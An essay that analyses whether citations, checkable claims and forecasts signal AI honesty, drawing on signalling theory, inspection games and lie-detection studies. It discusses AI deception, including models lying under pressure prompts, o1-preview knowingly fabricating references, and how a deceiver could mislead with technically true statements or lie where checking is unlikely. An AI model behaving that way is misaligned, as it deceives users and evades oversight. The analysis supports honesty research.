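# Checkable claims, citations and falsifiable predictions as evidence of AI honesty

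## Honesty, accuracy and claims that can be checked

AI systems that answer questions often cite references, and some also make forecasts. Both give outsiders a way to prove the system wrong, because a reader can look up the reference or wait for the date of the forecast. A checkable claim, in this sense, is a statement that someone other than the speaker could show to be false with finite effort, now or later. (Such predictions are usually called "falsifiable", a term philosophers of science use for theories that some possible observation would contradict.) People commonly take a willingness to make checkable claims as a sign of honesty, on the reasoning that a liar would not give others the means to expose the lie. Whether this reasoning holds for an AI system depends on what a deceptive system would do in the same position.

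Suppose the owner of an old house asks an AI system whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill. The system might just say yes, or it might say yes and link to a field trial of heat pumps in old houses. It could also predict an 80% chance that the bill for next January to March will be lower than this year's.

The owner learns almost nothing about the speaker from the bare answer. Someone could check it loosely against the bills, but it gives no date or amount, and a cold winter or a rise in electricity prices would explain away nearly any result. The link lets the owner check the answer with a click and some reading. Until somebody opens it, though, it is weak evidence, since a program that writes plausible sentences can write plausible links just as easily. The forecast commits the system to a date and a number, but it provides no further evidence for months. Even a higher bill in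 March would not refute it outright, because a forecaster who says 80% and has the odds right is still wrong one time in five.

### Being right and saying what one believes

Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs, while accuracy means being right. A person who sincerely repeats a common error is honest but inaccurate. A salesman who knows a product's faults and denies them is dishonest, however well informed he is. A liar with a mistaken belief may say something true by accident.

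Researchers can partly separate honesty from accuracy in experiments. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases around facts with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For each fact they wrote a "pressure prompt", a task in which a false statement would serve some purpose, and recorded what the model asserted. Separately, they asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way and counted a consistent reply as its belief. They classed a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the fact as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (a correlation of −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they still show that a system can improve on one measure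 while getting worse on the other. A higher score on a test that only counts right answers may therefore reflect greater knowledge without greater honesty. Ren and colleagues complain that developers present truthfulness benchmarks, which measure accuracy, as evaluations of honesty.

The weak point of their method is how it measures belief. If a model gave the same false answer under pressure and in the neutral questions, the test would record an honest mistake. This problem is general. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence by what the system itself assesses to be true, and concedes that the concept of honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot determine that assessment. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds that a system could change its own beliefs whenever it wanted to state a falsehood, and so mislead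 people while honestly saying what it believed.

### Three kinds of speaker behind one false sentence

Evidence of honesty is easier to interpret if we distinguish three kinds of speaker. An honest and competent speaker says what it believes and has good grounds for believing it. A careless speaker asserts things without finding out whether they are true. A deceiver would assert falsehoods when doing so benefits it. Applied to an AI system, "deceiver" describes a pattern of behaviour and assumes nothing about consciousness.

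*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked information and filled the gap with something plausible. It may have met mixed or negative evidence but agreed with what the user seemed to think, because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that was better served by making the user hopeful. The output is the same in all three cases, so it reveals little about why the model made the claim. The first case is carelessness and the third is deceit, but the second is harder to classify. Shi and colleagues put most such flattery near the careless end, as a side effect of training, but a model that reliably says false things when doing so wins approval already behaves much as a deceiver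 would.

Shi and colleagues use "deception" broadly, for any output that systematically produces false beliefs, whatever the cause. They reserve "strategic" deception for cases with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the output for that reason. Comparing one output with the facts cannot establish any of this. An investigator has to vary the incentives and see whether the falsehoods change with them, compare stated intentions with later actions, or examine the model's written reasoning or internal states.

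Checking a claim tests its accuracy directly but gives only indirect evidence of the speaker's honesty. A failed check is evidence that the speaker is not both honest and competent, though competent people do make mistakes. It doesn't show whether the speaker was careless or deceitful. A passed check doesn't rule out either, because careless speakers are sometimes right and deceivers tell the truth when it suits them.

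This matters most in practice for fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist. Most of the evidence suggests that they come from carelessness, although their invented authors, years and journals make them look like lies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students taking a hard exam. They argue that models guess because training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. On this account, a fabricated citation is a guess written in the format of a reference.

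There is also some evidence that models fabricate knowingly. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports that the company used another model to check for deception in the reasoning that o1-preview wrote before answering about 100,000 artificial prompts. In 43 cases, or 0.04%, o1-preview made something up and its reasoning suggested that it was aware of doing so, mostly when a user wanted references and the model had no internet access to find any. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived for a reason other than satisfying the request, and inventing a reference to satisfy a user is very different from inventing one to promote a conclusion of the model's own. The 0.04% is a share of all responses, so the share of fabricated references that the model knew to be fabricated could be far higher. The monitor was right 92% of the time on a small test set, so it may have missed many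 cases. The method also depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answer, which OpenAI calls an open question.

Codes of conduct can treat careless and deliberate false citations alike. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that a researcher who inserts non-existent references without verifying them has done something indistinguishable from falsification, a recognised form of scientific misconduct. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found such references in nearly 300 papers from major conferences on language processing. Treating the two alike seems right as a rule for authors, because they have a duty to check their references. But someone deciding what else to believe from the same source needs to know whether the errors were careless or deliberate, because a careless speaker's errors should fall more or less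 anywhere, while a deceiver's will cluster where it has something to gain.

### Signs that impostors can copy

In economics and sociology, a signal is an observable act from which an audience infers a hidden trait of whoever performs it. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee. A dealer who knows that the cars are bad cannot afford the repairs, so the guarantee is evidence that the cars are good. A signal separates honest from dishonest parties when they act differently; if both act alike, they pool, and the act reveals nothing. Cheap talk is a message, such as "these are good cars", that the sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false.

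A signal need not be intentional. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) counts any observable output that carries information as a signal, and notes that signals can acquire their meaning through selection, as in biology, without anybody planning it. The theory can therefore apply to AI systems, whose habits come from training. Writing about AI companies, Rosenstock also argues that a declaration of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent; it must accompany ethical behaviour reliably enough to be informative. Likewise, a chatbot's assurance that it has verified its sources is evidence only if such assurances accompany actual verification reliably enough.

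Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta built an account of trust on this theory. They call the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy *krypta* and the observable signs of them *manifesta*. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that a person deciding whether to trust therefore faces two problems. The primary problem is whether the other party will do what is hoped for. Because honesty is invisible, the truster looks for signs of it, and the secondary problem is whether to trust those signs. Anyone who knows which signs people look for has a reason to display them. Beckert's *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* quotes Bacharach and Gambetta's answer, that a sign is safe from mimics if people who have the quality can display it easily and opportunists would find it too burdensome.

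Beckert doubts that many signs reliably separate trustworthy people from impostors. People learn which signs win trust and work to produce them, until the signs are too common to show who is trustworthy. He also discusses an objection from the economist Partha Dasgupta, that a dishonest party may be willing to spend more than an honest one on looking trustworthy, in which case everybody ends up displaying the sign. References in AI answers seem open to both problems. A system has to find and read a real trial of heat pumps before citing it but can invent one in a line of text, so references are, if anything, easier to fake than to provide honestly.

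In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) apply similar reasoning to the design of AI products. They define a trustworthiness cue as anything in a system that can contribute to a user's trust. They consider a cue warranted when the system's creator uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the underlying model, and it leads users to about the right amount of trust. They mention a link to an external website as a cue that may sway users without reflecting anything about the model. To discourage deceptive cues, they recommend "expensive" ones, which the creator can present believably only by spending money, time or effort, such as audit trails, certification by an established review board, and thorough documentation.

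The recommendation is sensible, but expense alone does not distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones. A rich, dishonest company can pay for documentation that a small, honest one may be unable to afford, a drawback that Liao and Sundar partly acknowledge when they warn about marginalising small firms. Dishonest companies have to face a greater penalty than honest ones. A citation or forecast might achieve this even though it is nearly free to produce, because the penalty comes later and falls mainly on those whose claims turn out false. This works only if somebody checks the claims and the speaker loses something when they are found to be false. How likely and how large that loss must be can be calculated exactly.

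An honest speaker may also have no reason to signal honesty. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe an earlier experiment by Bolle and Kaehler in which players could make a costly gift to show that they were trustworthy. Theory predicted that honest players would pay for the gift only when they were unlikely to be trusted without it, and the results fit this prediction fairly closely. If users already believe answers without sources, a missing source is poor evidence that an AI is dishonest.

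### How much an act should move the reader

These considerations come down to how much more likely an honest speaker is than a deceiver to act this way, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio.

likelihood ratio = P(act, if the speaker is honest) ÷ P(act, if the speaker is a deceiver)

The odds one should give after the act are the odds one gave before it, multiplied by this ratio. Under perfect pooling the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. The more completely an act separates the two speakers, the further the ratio is from 1.

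Suppose the owner of the old house starts at even odds that the system is honest or a deceiver, and that either kind of system would attach a link to 90 of every 100 such answers (the numbers here are invented). The link by itself should then change nothing. Now the owner opens it and finds that the trial supports the answer. If this would happen with 80 of 100 answers from an honest system and 40 of 100 from a deceiver, the ratio is 2, and the probability of honesty rises from 50% to about 67%. If the link instead led to a trial that does not exist, the useful comparison would be between carelessness and deceit. A careless system might invent a trial in 20 of 100 answers, while a deceiver with any foresight might do so in only 5, because a missing source is easy to discover. The invented trial would then be four times as likely to come from a careless system as from a deceitful one, though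 it would still ruin the system's reputation for accuracy.

The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the deceiver, and most disagreement about such evidence will be over those assumptions. It also depends on describing the act correctly. Giving a source and giving a source that holds up when someone reads it are different acts with different likelihood ratios, and readers who do not open the links have observed only the first.

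### When and how a claim can be checked

A reader with no training can check within a minute whether a link opens or a quotation appears in its source. This establishes only that the source exists and contains the words. Shi and colleagues list real citations taken out of context and real sources used selectively among the ways a model can mislead, and they warn that technically true statements get past simple fact-checking. A deceptive system might therefore use such statements rather than false ones. Researchers have studied this kind of deception far less than fabrication. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only three touch on misleading framing.

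Judging whether a source supports a claim often takes expertise. A cited field trial may be real and report lower heating bills, but have covered only houses whose owners had insulated them first. The owner of an old house could miss this, where a heating engineer would see it in a few minutes. Both can check the claim in principle, but checking takes the owner much more effort, so a deceiver who can tell which of them is asking runs less risk of being caught when it is the owner.

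It may take months or years before a prediction can be checked, but checking it then requires little expertise if the forecaster set the terms in advance. Until then, the forecaster benefits from any trust people place in the prediction. A probability other than 0% or 100% is compatible with either outcome, so a record of many forecasts provides much stronger evidence than any single forecast.

A formal proof is at the other extreme. Its author writes every step in a language that a computer can parse, and a program verifies that each step follows from the rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's description of it in English. Beyond that, nobody needs to trust the author. An accepted proof is also weak evidence of the author's honesty, because a dishonest author would need a valid proof too to get the theorem accepted.

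## When risking refutation separates honest speakers from deceivers

The AI system in the heat pump example could avoid naming a field trial and say only that heat pumps generally do well in old houses. That claim is too vague to refute. A named trial may deserve more weight, depending on what honest and deceptive speakers stand to gain and lose by naming it, and we can work out when it does with simple algebra.

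Let B be what a speaker gets when readers believe a checkable claim, u what it gets for the uncheckable alternative, and L what it loses when someone refutes the claim. The unit could be money, approval or reward in training, since only the relative sizes matter. Let q be the chance that someone exposes a false claim, which is the chance that anyone checks, p, multiplied by the chance that a check reveals the error, d. If one owner in five opens the link, and half of those would notice that the trial does not support the answer, q is 10%.

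### How large the penalty must be

A deceiver that tells a checkable lie gets B if nobody exposes it and loses L if somebody does. Its average return is therefore

(1 − q)·B − q·L

while the vague claim brings in u with no risk. The lie is the worse choice when (1 − q)·B − q·L < u. Collecting the terms in q gives B − u < q·(B + L), so the deceiver avoids the checkable lie when

q > (B − u) / (B + L).

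An honest speaker has the same payoffs but is wrong less often. If it errs at rate e, someone refutes it with probability e·q, and it still gains by making the checkable claim when

e·q < (B − u) / (B + L).

Checkable claims separate the two speakers only if both inequalities hold. When q is too low, both speakers make checkable claims, so readers can't use the claims to tell them apart. When e·q is too high, even the honest speaker stays vague, and readers again can't tell the two apart. Because e is less than 1, there is always some range in between.

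Suppose B is 1 and a vague answer earns nothing, so u is 0. The deceiver's inequality then becomes L > (1 − q)/q. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty must exceed 9 times the gain; at 1%, it must exceed 99 times. The table also gives the penalty above which an honest speaker would stop making checkable claims, all in multiples of the gain.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Deters the deceiver above | Silences an honest speaker with 5% errors above | Silences an honest speaker with 50% errors above |
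|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 39 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 199 | 19 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,999 | 199 |

Almost any penalty for refuted claims that would deter a liar would still leave an accurate, honest speaker willing to make checkable claims. But if an honest speaker is wrong half the time, a penalty two or three times the minimum needed to deter the liar will deter the honest speaker too. Vagueness is therefore poor evidence of deceit on hard questions, where even honest experts are often wrong.

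The fallback u, which a speaker earns by giving a vague answer, also matters. If u is half of what a believed checkable claim earns, a penalty of 4 is enough to deter a deceiver at 10% exposure, because the deceiver has less reason to take the risk. But a higher u also gives honest speakers less reason to make checkable claims. With a penalty of 9 and 10% exposure, an honest speaker who is wrong 5% of the time gains nothing from a checkable claim once u reaches 0.95. Similarly, in Bolle and Kaehler's gift experiment, people whom others already trusted had little reason to pay for proof.

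The condition rules out checkable lies, but a deceiver can still make checkable claims that are true. For example, a deceiver with a good heat pump to sell will cite the trial. Citing sources can therefore distinguish a deceiver from an honest speaker only on questions where the deceiver would prefer to say something false. The value of q also varies from claim to claim, so a deceiver can choose where to lie.

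### One reader and a hundred

In a private chat, the probability of exposure, q, depends on a single reader. If that reader has a 1% chance of exposing a falsehood, and the liar gains 1 when it goes unexposed, the penalty for exposure must exceed 99 to deter the lie. If 100 people read the same claim in a published text, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of exposure is then about 63%, so with the gain still fixed at 1, the penalty needs to exceed only about 0.6.

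This calculation overstates the chance that readers will catch an error in published text, because it assumes that they are independent, and they often aren't. If none of the 100 knows enough to notice that the field trial covered only insulated houses, they are no more likely to find the error than one reader would be. Each may also assume that somebody else has checked. Even if a reader does find the error, the speaker loses nothing unless that reader tells other people.

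The gain from a lie may also grow with the audience. Suppose the lie earns 1 from each of 100 readers, and a single exposure wipes out the whole gain. The penalty then has to exceed about 58, which is only moderately lower than the 99 needed in a private chat. Publication helps most when the speaker's gain is the same however many people read the claim, as with acceptance of a paper.

AI chatbots answer a huge audience one reader at a time. A hundred owners of old houses might all get the same false answer about heat pumps, and the one who noticed would probably just close the chat without complaining. If someone collected and compared complaints, the hundred chats would be more like a published text.

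### Why checking undermines itself

So far q has been fixed, but readers decide whether to check, and checking makes sense only if they expect to find something. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent's choices as fixed odds. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the example of a driver who asks only how likely the police are to catch speeders, even though the police adjust their patrols to how people drive.

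If nobody lies, checking is a waste of time, so readers stop. Speakers can then gain by lying. When lies become common, readers have reason to check again, and speakers no longer gain by lying. Game theorists call this the inspection game. It has an equilibrium in which speakers lie some of the time and readers check some of the time, at rates where neither side gains by changing, but none in which each side always makes the same choice.

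The reader's side is easy to solve. A check costs c. If a share x of claims are lies, a check catches one with probability x·d and so avoids a harm h. Checking is worth its cost on average when x·d·h > c, so the share of lies settles near

x = c / (d·h).

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and reveals half of the lies, and believing a lie wastes an hour. The share of lies then settles near 3/(0.5 × 60), or 10%. At that rate, checking 100 claims would take 300 minutes and catch 5 of the 10 lies, which saves 300 minutes. If only 5% of claims were lies, checking would take twice as much time as it saved, and a sensible reader would stop. At 20%, it would save twice the time it took.

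The deceiver's payoffs determine how often readers check. The deceiver is indifferent between lying and vagueness when p·d equals (B − u)/(B + L). With B at 1, u at 0 and L at 9, p·d is 10%, so readers check 20% of claims. If the penalty L rises to 99, readers need to check only 2% of claims to keep deceivers indifferent, but the share of lies stays at 10% because c/(d·h), which sets it, hasn't changed. In this equilibrium, harsher penalties reduce checking but not lying. Faster checks do reduce lying, and if a check took 30 seconds, the share of lies would settle at under 2%.

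Ishikawa and Fontanari derive the same result for crime. In their model, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the gain from the crime divided by the punishment. (Their formula has no B + L because their criminal keeps the gain even when caught, whereas an exposed lie here earns nothing.) Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior.

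People don't quite behave this way. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version of the game at the University of Leipzig. Some could steal money from each other's accounts, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other. Theory predicted that half of the potential thieves would steal in both conditions, while the higher punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20%. Instead, the higher punishment reduced both theft and inspection, and it reduced theft more strongly. Inspectors cut back less than the theory predicted, which kept theft less attractive. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. This is somewhat reassuring about human readers facing human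 liars, but these players saw after every round what their opponent had done, while someone who reads an AI answer without checking it usually never learns whether it was true.

Ishikawa and Fontanari drop the assumption that players are perfect strategists and let them copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, violations and inspections rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycles by eliminating one of the behaviours, and large penalties make it more likely that violations disappear. But when inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty has no effect. If the initial proportion of violators is below the ratio of inspection cost to reward, inspecting costs more than it earns, so the inspectors give up first and the violators take over.

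Something similar can happen in the simple version with readers and AI systems. The equilibrium share of 10% refers to all the checkable claims that readers see, including those from honest speakers. If deceivers make only 4% of these claims, and readers know that most speakers are honest, the deceivers could lie every time and it still wouldn't be worthwhile for readers to check.

Honest mistakes have the opposite effect. Catching a mistake saves a reader as much time as catching a lie, so the combined share of mistakes and lies settles near c/(d·h). When honest speakers are often wrong, readers have reason to check, and their checks also expose liars. As systems make fewer careless errors, readers have less reason to check, and a deceptive system is less likely to be caught. Readers also tend to count only the harm to themselves. A check that would spare 100 people an hour each is worth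 far more than the 3 minutes it takes, but no single reader gets all of that benefit.

### Costs for everyone and costs for liars

The economist Michael Spence developed the classic theory of how a costly act can reveal a hidden quality. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot see how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education applicants have. Spence argued that a signal like education can distinguish applicants only if it costs the able ones less, because otherwise everyone would get the same amount.

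One of the examples has two groups of workers. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer, and each unit of education costs them 1 in money, time and effort. More able workers are worth 2, and each unit costs them half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able skip the education if 2 − y is less than 1, which means y is above 1. The more able get it if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, which means y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

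The penalty for refutation has the same structure. Compared with making a checkable claim and never being refuted, a liar loses q·(B + L) on average and an honest speaker loses e·q·(B + L). If the honest speaker errs 5% of the time, the liar's expected loss is 20 times as high, a much bigger gap than the factor of two in Spence's example. A range of penalties can separate liars from honest speakers, just as a range of education requirements can separate workers by ability. Raising the penalty above the minimum that works hurts honest speakers who make mistakes, just as raising the education requirement hurts able workers, and neither improves the separation.

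The main difference is that every able worker in this model pays for an education that doesn't change their ability, while an honest speaker is penalized only for errors that someone catches. The speaker can show honesty without an upfront expense only if somebody checks the claims, whereas an employer only has to confirm that the applicant has the degree.

Spence wrote about people who look for work too rarely to acquire a reputation, and he treated the cost of the signal as a substitute for one. A chatbot answers millions of questions, so it could in principle earn a reputation for reliable claims if someone keeps a record of how accurate they are.

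### When silence counts against the speaker

A reader can also learn from the absence of a checkable claim. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller with a box of apples that buyers cannot open before paying. Buyers can easily count the apples afterwards, so they would discover a false label, but the seller may leave the box unlabelled or write "at least six apples". Buyers should take that label to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, they should take an unlabelled box to be empty. The seller can therefore do no better than disclose the true number, even when it is low.

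Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

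Applied to an AI system, the argument would be that when an answer has no source, the owner of the old house should assume that no good source exists. But this holds only under strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, whereas a reader seldom knows whether an AI system has a relevant trial to cite, and so can't tell a system that has none from one that is hiding an unfavourable one. Both models also rule out lying, which is equivalent to assuming that every lie is exposed and that the penalty is large enough to deter it. Where exposure is unlikely, a system with nothing to cite can invent a source and look better than one that honestly cites nothing. Readers who penalise missing sources without checking the ones they are given therefore encourage systems to invent them.

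The argument is more useful when a reader asks a direct question. If the owner asks whether the houses in the trial were insulated and the system has the trial open, an evasive answer is a bad sign.

Grossman also considers qualities that are too expensive to verify, such as a car's workmanship. A guarantee like the used-car dealer's can stand in for a statement about workmanship, because breakdowns are easy to see. Similarly, a forecast can stand in for an AI system's reasoning. The owner cannot easily judge an engineering argument about heat loss, but can check a forecast of the heating bill when the bill arrives.

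### Claims that come in degrees

The separation condition assumes a claim is either true or false. Many misleading claims are exaggerations, such as calling modest evidence strong, and a penalty that would stop an outright lie may do much less to deter them. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender whose quality is between 0 and 1 and who wants to seem better than it is. The sender can claim any quality, but loses more the further the claim is from the truth. Kartik lists several possible reasons for this loss, including random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying.

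In equilibrium almost everyone exaggerates, and the audience knows it. A sender of quality 0.5 might claim 0.6, and the audience would correctly read 0.6 as 0.5. Nobody is systematically fooled, but a sender who told the literal truth would be underrated. Each sender has to claim a little more than the senders just below, so those near the top of the scale run out of higher claims to make. They cluster on the highest claims, where the audience can no longer tell them apart exactly. Separation is therefore incomplete however large the penalty for lying, as long as it is finite.

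In Kartik's main example, qualities are spread evenly, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by an amount b, and the cost of lying is k times the square of the exaggeration. The highest quality that can still reveal itself is at most

1 − (b/k)·(1 − exp(−k/b)).

When k equals b, at most 37% of senders can separate. This maximum rises to 90% when k is ten times b, and to 99% when k is a hundred times b. With no cost of lying, the model reduces to cheap talk. As the cost grows without limit, the model approaches the truthful disclosure of Grossman and Milgrom.

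A higher penalty still makes claims more informative, but a reader should be most careful with the strongest ones, because exaggerators and speakers who have conclusive evidence both claim to have it. A modest claim is more informative, because a speaker with a better case would have made a stronger one.

### When effort becomes cheap

Many signs of sincerity or competence work because they take effort. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) uses "mental proof" to mean an observable act that certifies something about a person's mind, such as a detailed apology that shows regret or a cold email that shows real interest in a company. AI systems can now write both in seconds. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that the damage depends on whose effort AI reduces. If people who used to find the act hard can now do it as easily as everyone else, the act no longer distinguishes them. If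 AI halves the effort for everyone, some difference remains, and the signal is weaker but still useful.

In the education example, if both groups' costs halve, employers have to double the requirement, from between 1 and 2 units to between 2 and 4, to keep the groups separate. If the two groups' costs become equal, no requirement can separate them.

Evidence of both the loss and the adjustment comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when some workers there got an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. Employers shifted their attention to workers' job histories. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to model the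 market and simulate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, than before language models. This is an extreme case, and it leaves out some of the ways employers might adapt.

A long list of references no longer shows even that somebody spent time in a library. But the penalty for a false claim doesn't depend on the effort of writing it, so making text easier to produce doesn't change the separation condition. It could still lower q if readers have many more claims to check in the same number of hours.

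The more serious doubt is whether an AI system faces any penalty. A human expert who is caught inventing a source may lose clients or a job. A chatbot has no income to lose and often carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so it may lose nothing when a user refutes it. The model may be penalised only if the developer gives it a lower reward in training for claims that fail a check, or replaces it with another model. Lost sales affect the model's behaviour only if the developer responds to them. During training, at least, the developer can choose the size of the penalty, L. Suppose graders catch one false citation in a hundred, a believed citation earns one point, and a vague answer earns nothing. They must then deduct more than 99 points for each false citation they catch to make false citations score worse on average than vague answers. After release, nobody knows how large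 L is, or whether the model would behave differently if it were larger.

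## What human liars do with checkable details

Human liars usually have something to lose, and psychologists have measured how this affects what they say. As part of this research, Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed a lie-detection method called the "verifiability approach". It starts from what Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, call the liars' dilemma. Liars want to give many details because they know a detailed story sounds more believable, but they also know that an investigator may check those details and find a false one. They can escape the dilemma by giving many details that nobody can check.

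*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) compares two alibis for a burglary. A suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen gives the police little to check. If she says she was on the number 25 bus, a driver, a ticket or a camera might contradict her. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) counts an activity as checkable if a named person took part in it or witnessed it, if a camera recorded it, or if it left a trace such as a phone call or a receipt.

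In these studies, coders go through each statement and count small units of information. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a participant who claims to have bought a sandwich on campus. The filling, the name of the stand and the five-minute wait each count as a detail. The exchange at the counter is checkable because an investigator could work out from the place and time who was serving. Coders ignore the participant's remark that the choice was overwhelming. They judge only whether someone could check a detail, and nobody checks it, so they are in the same position as a reader who sees a link in an AI answer and hasn't opened it.

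### How large the difference is

In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), 38 people wrote about what they had done in a recent 30-minute period. Some told the truth and others lied. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth-tellers but about as many uncheckable ones. Counting only checkable details classified 79% of the writers correctly, compared with 63% for counting all details.

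Later studies found a smaller difference on average. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons from 14 studies with 1,532 participants. Liars again gave fewer checkable details (g = 0.42), and the number of uncheckable details did not reliably distinguish liars from truth-tellers. Another meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), pooled 28 comparisons and found a similar effect of 0.49.

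An effect size of 0.42 means that the two averages differ by 0.42 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group vary. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the curves overlap by about 83%. If one honest person and one liar are picked at random, the honest person will have given more checkable details about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the count were useless.

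Suppose a reader starts at even odds and learns only that a statement has more checkable details than the midpoint between the averages for honest and false statements. About 58% of honest statements would pass that mark, and so would 42% of false ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 58%. Checkable details that nobody has checked are therefore weak evidence of honesty in people, much weaker than a reader would infer from the 79% in the first experiment.

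### Telling people that someone may check

The difference grows when interviewers use an "information protocol", in which they tell people that the investigator may check their details and ask them to include checkable ones where they can. In a follow-up experiment reported in *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and gave half of them this warning. The warning led the honest people to give more checkable details but had no such effect on the liars. Across studies that used the protocol, Vrij and colleagues report an effect of g = 0.80. At that size, the overlap between the two groups falls to about 69%, and a count above the midpoint raises the chance that a person is honest from 50% to about 66%.

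Honest people seldom report everything they remember at first, partly because they don't know how much the interviewer wants. When asked for more detail, someone who really took the bus can easily add that she paid by card. A liar can add only false details, which now seem riskier, or true ones that may not support the story. In terms of the separation condition, the warning makes speakers expect a higher chance of exposure, which matters much more to liars. Lie detection tools are generally easy to beat, but this method works better when people know about it.

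In *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) asked 410 people to write an email to a doctor requesting sick leave for COVID-19. Half said they had had the disease, and the other half had to pretend.

| Group | Checkable details | All details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 4.7 | 19.0 |
| Honest, warned | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| Faking, no warning | 2.4 | 9.1 |
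| Faking, warned | 2.3 | 14.9 |

The fakers who received the warning included roughly six more details than those who did not, but on average none of the extra details were checkable. This fits the liars' dilemma. But the honest writers had real tests and prescriptions to mention, nobody received a reward for being convincing, and the researchers verified none of the details.

Most earlier studies of faked illness did not find the difference. Ribatti and colleagues describe one in which people faking symptoms responded to the warning by inventing checkable details, and wrote more than the honest participants. Liars who don't believe the warning, or don't mind it, may learn from it what a convincing story should contain.

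### Weaknesses in the evidence

Verschuere and colleagues repeated the warned half of the mock-crime experiment at the University of Amsterdam, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis. They had 34 students steal and copy an exam while 38 others went about their normal business on campus. Everyone then wrote an innocent account of the previous 15 minutes. The honest students gave 7.2 checkable details on average and the liars 3.8, an effect of 0.50. The original effect was 1.14. The original experiment covered 30 minutes, which gave honest people more to report, so the two results are not perfectly comparable. Still, this may have been the first independent test. A review had found 13 earlier reports on the method, and at least one of its three inventors was a co-author of every one. (Verschuere had also collaborated with two of them on other work.)

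Checkability itself may not matter. In Amsterdam, the total number of details separated the groups with an effect of 0.80, better than the number of checkable ones did, and Verschuere and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the original data. The honest students gave more uncheckable details too. Liars may just say less. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which people carried out a mission and had to lie only about the reason for it. The interviewer asked only what they had done, which they could answer truthfully, but they chose to keep the story simple and gave fewer details than people who had nothing to hide.

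If so, someone could count all the details, checkable or not. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* calls total detail the most diagnostic verbal cue but an impractical one, because interviewers often have no time to transcribe and count. This would hardly be a problem with text on a screen. A bigger problem with AI answers is that users and developers can make them as long as they like.

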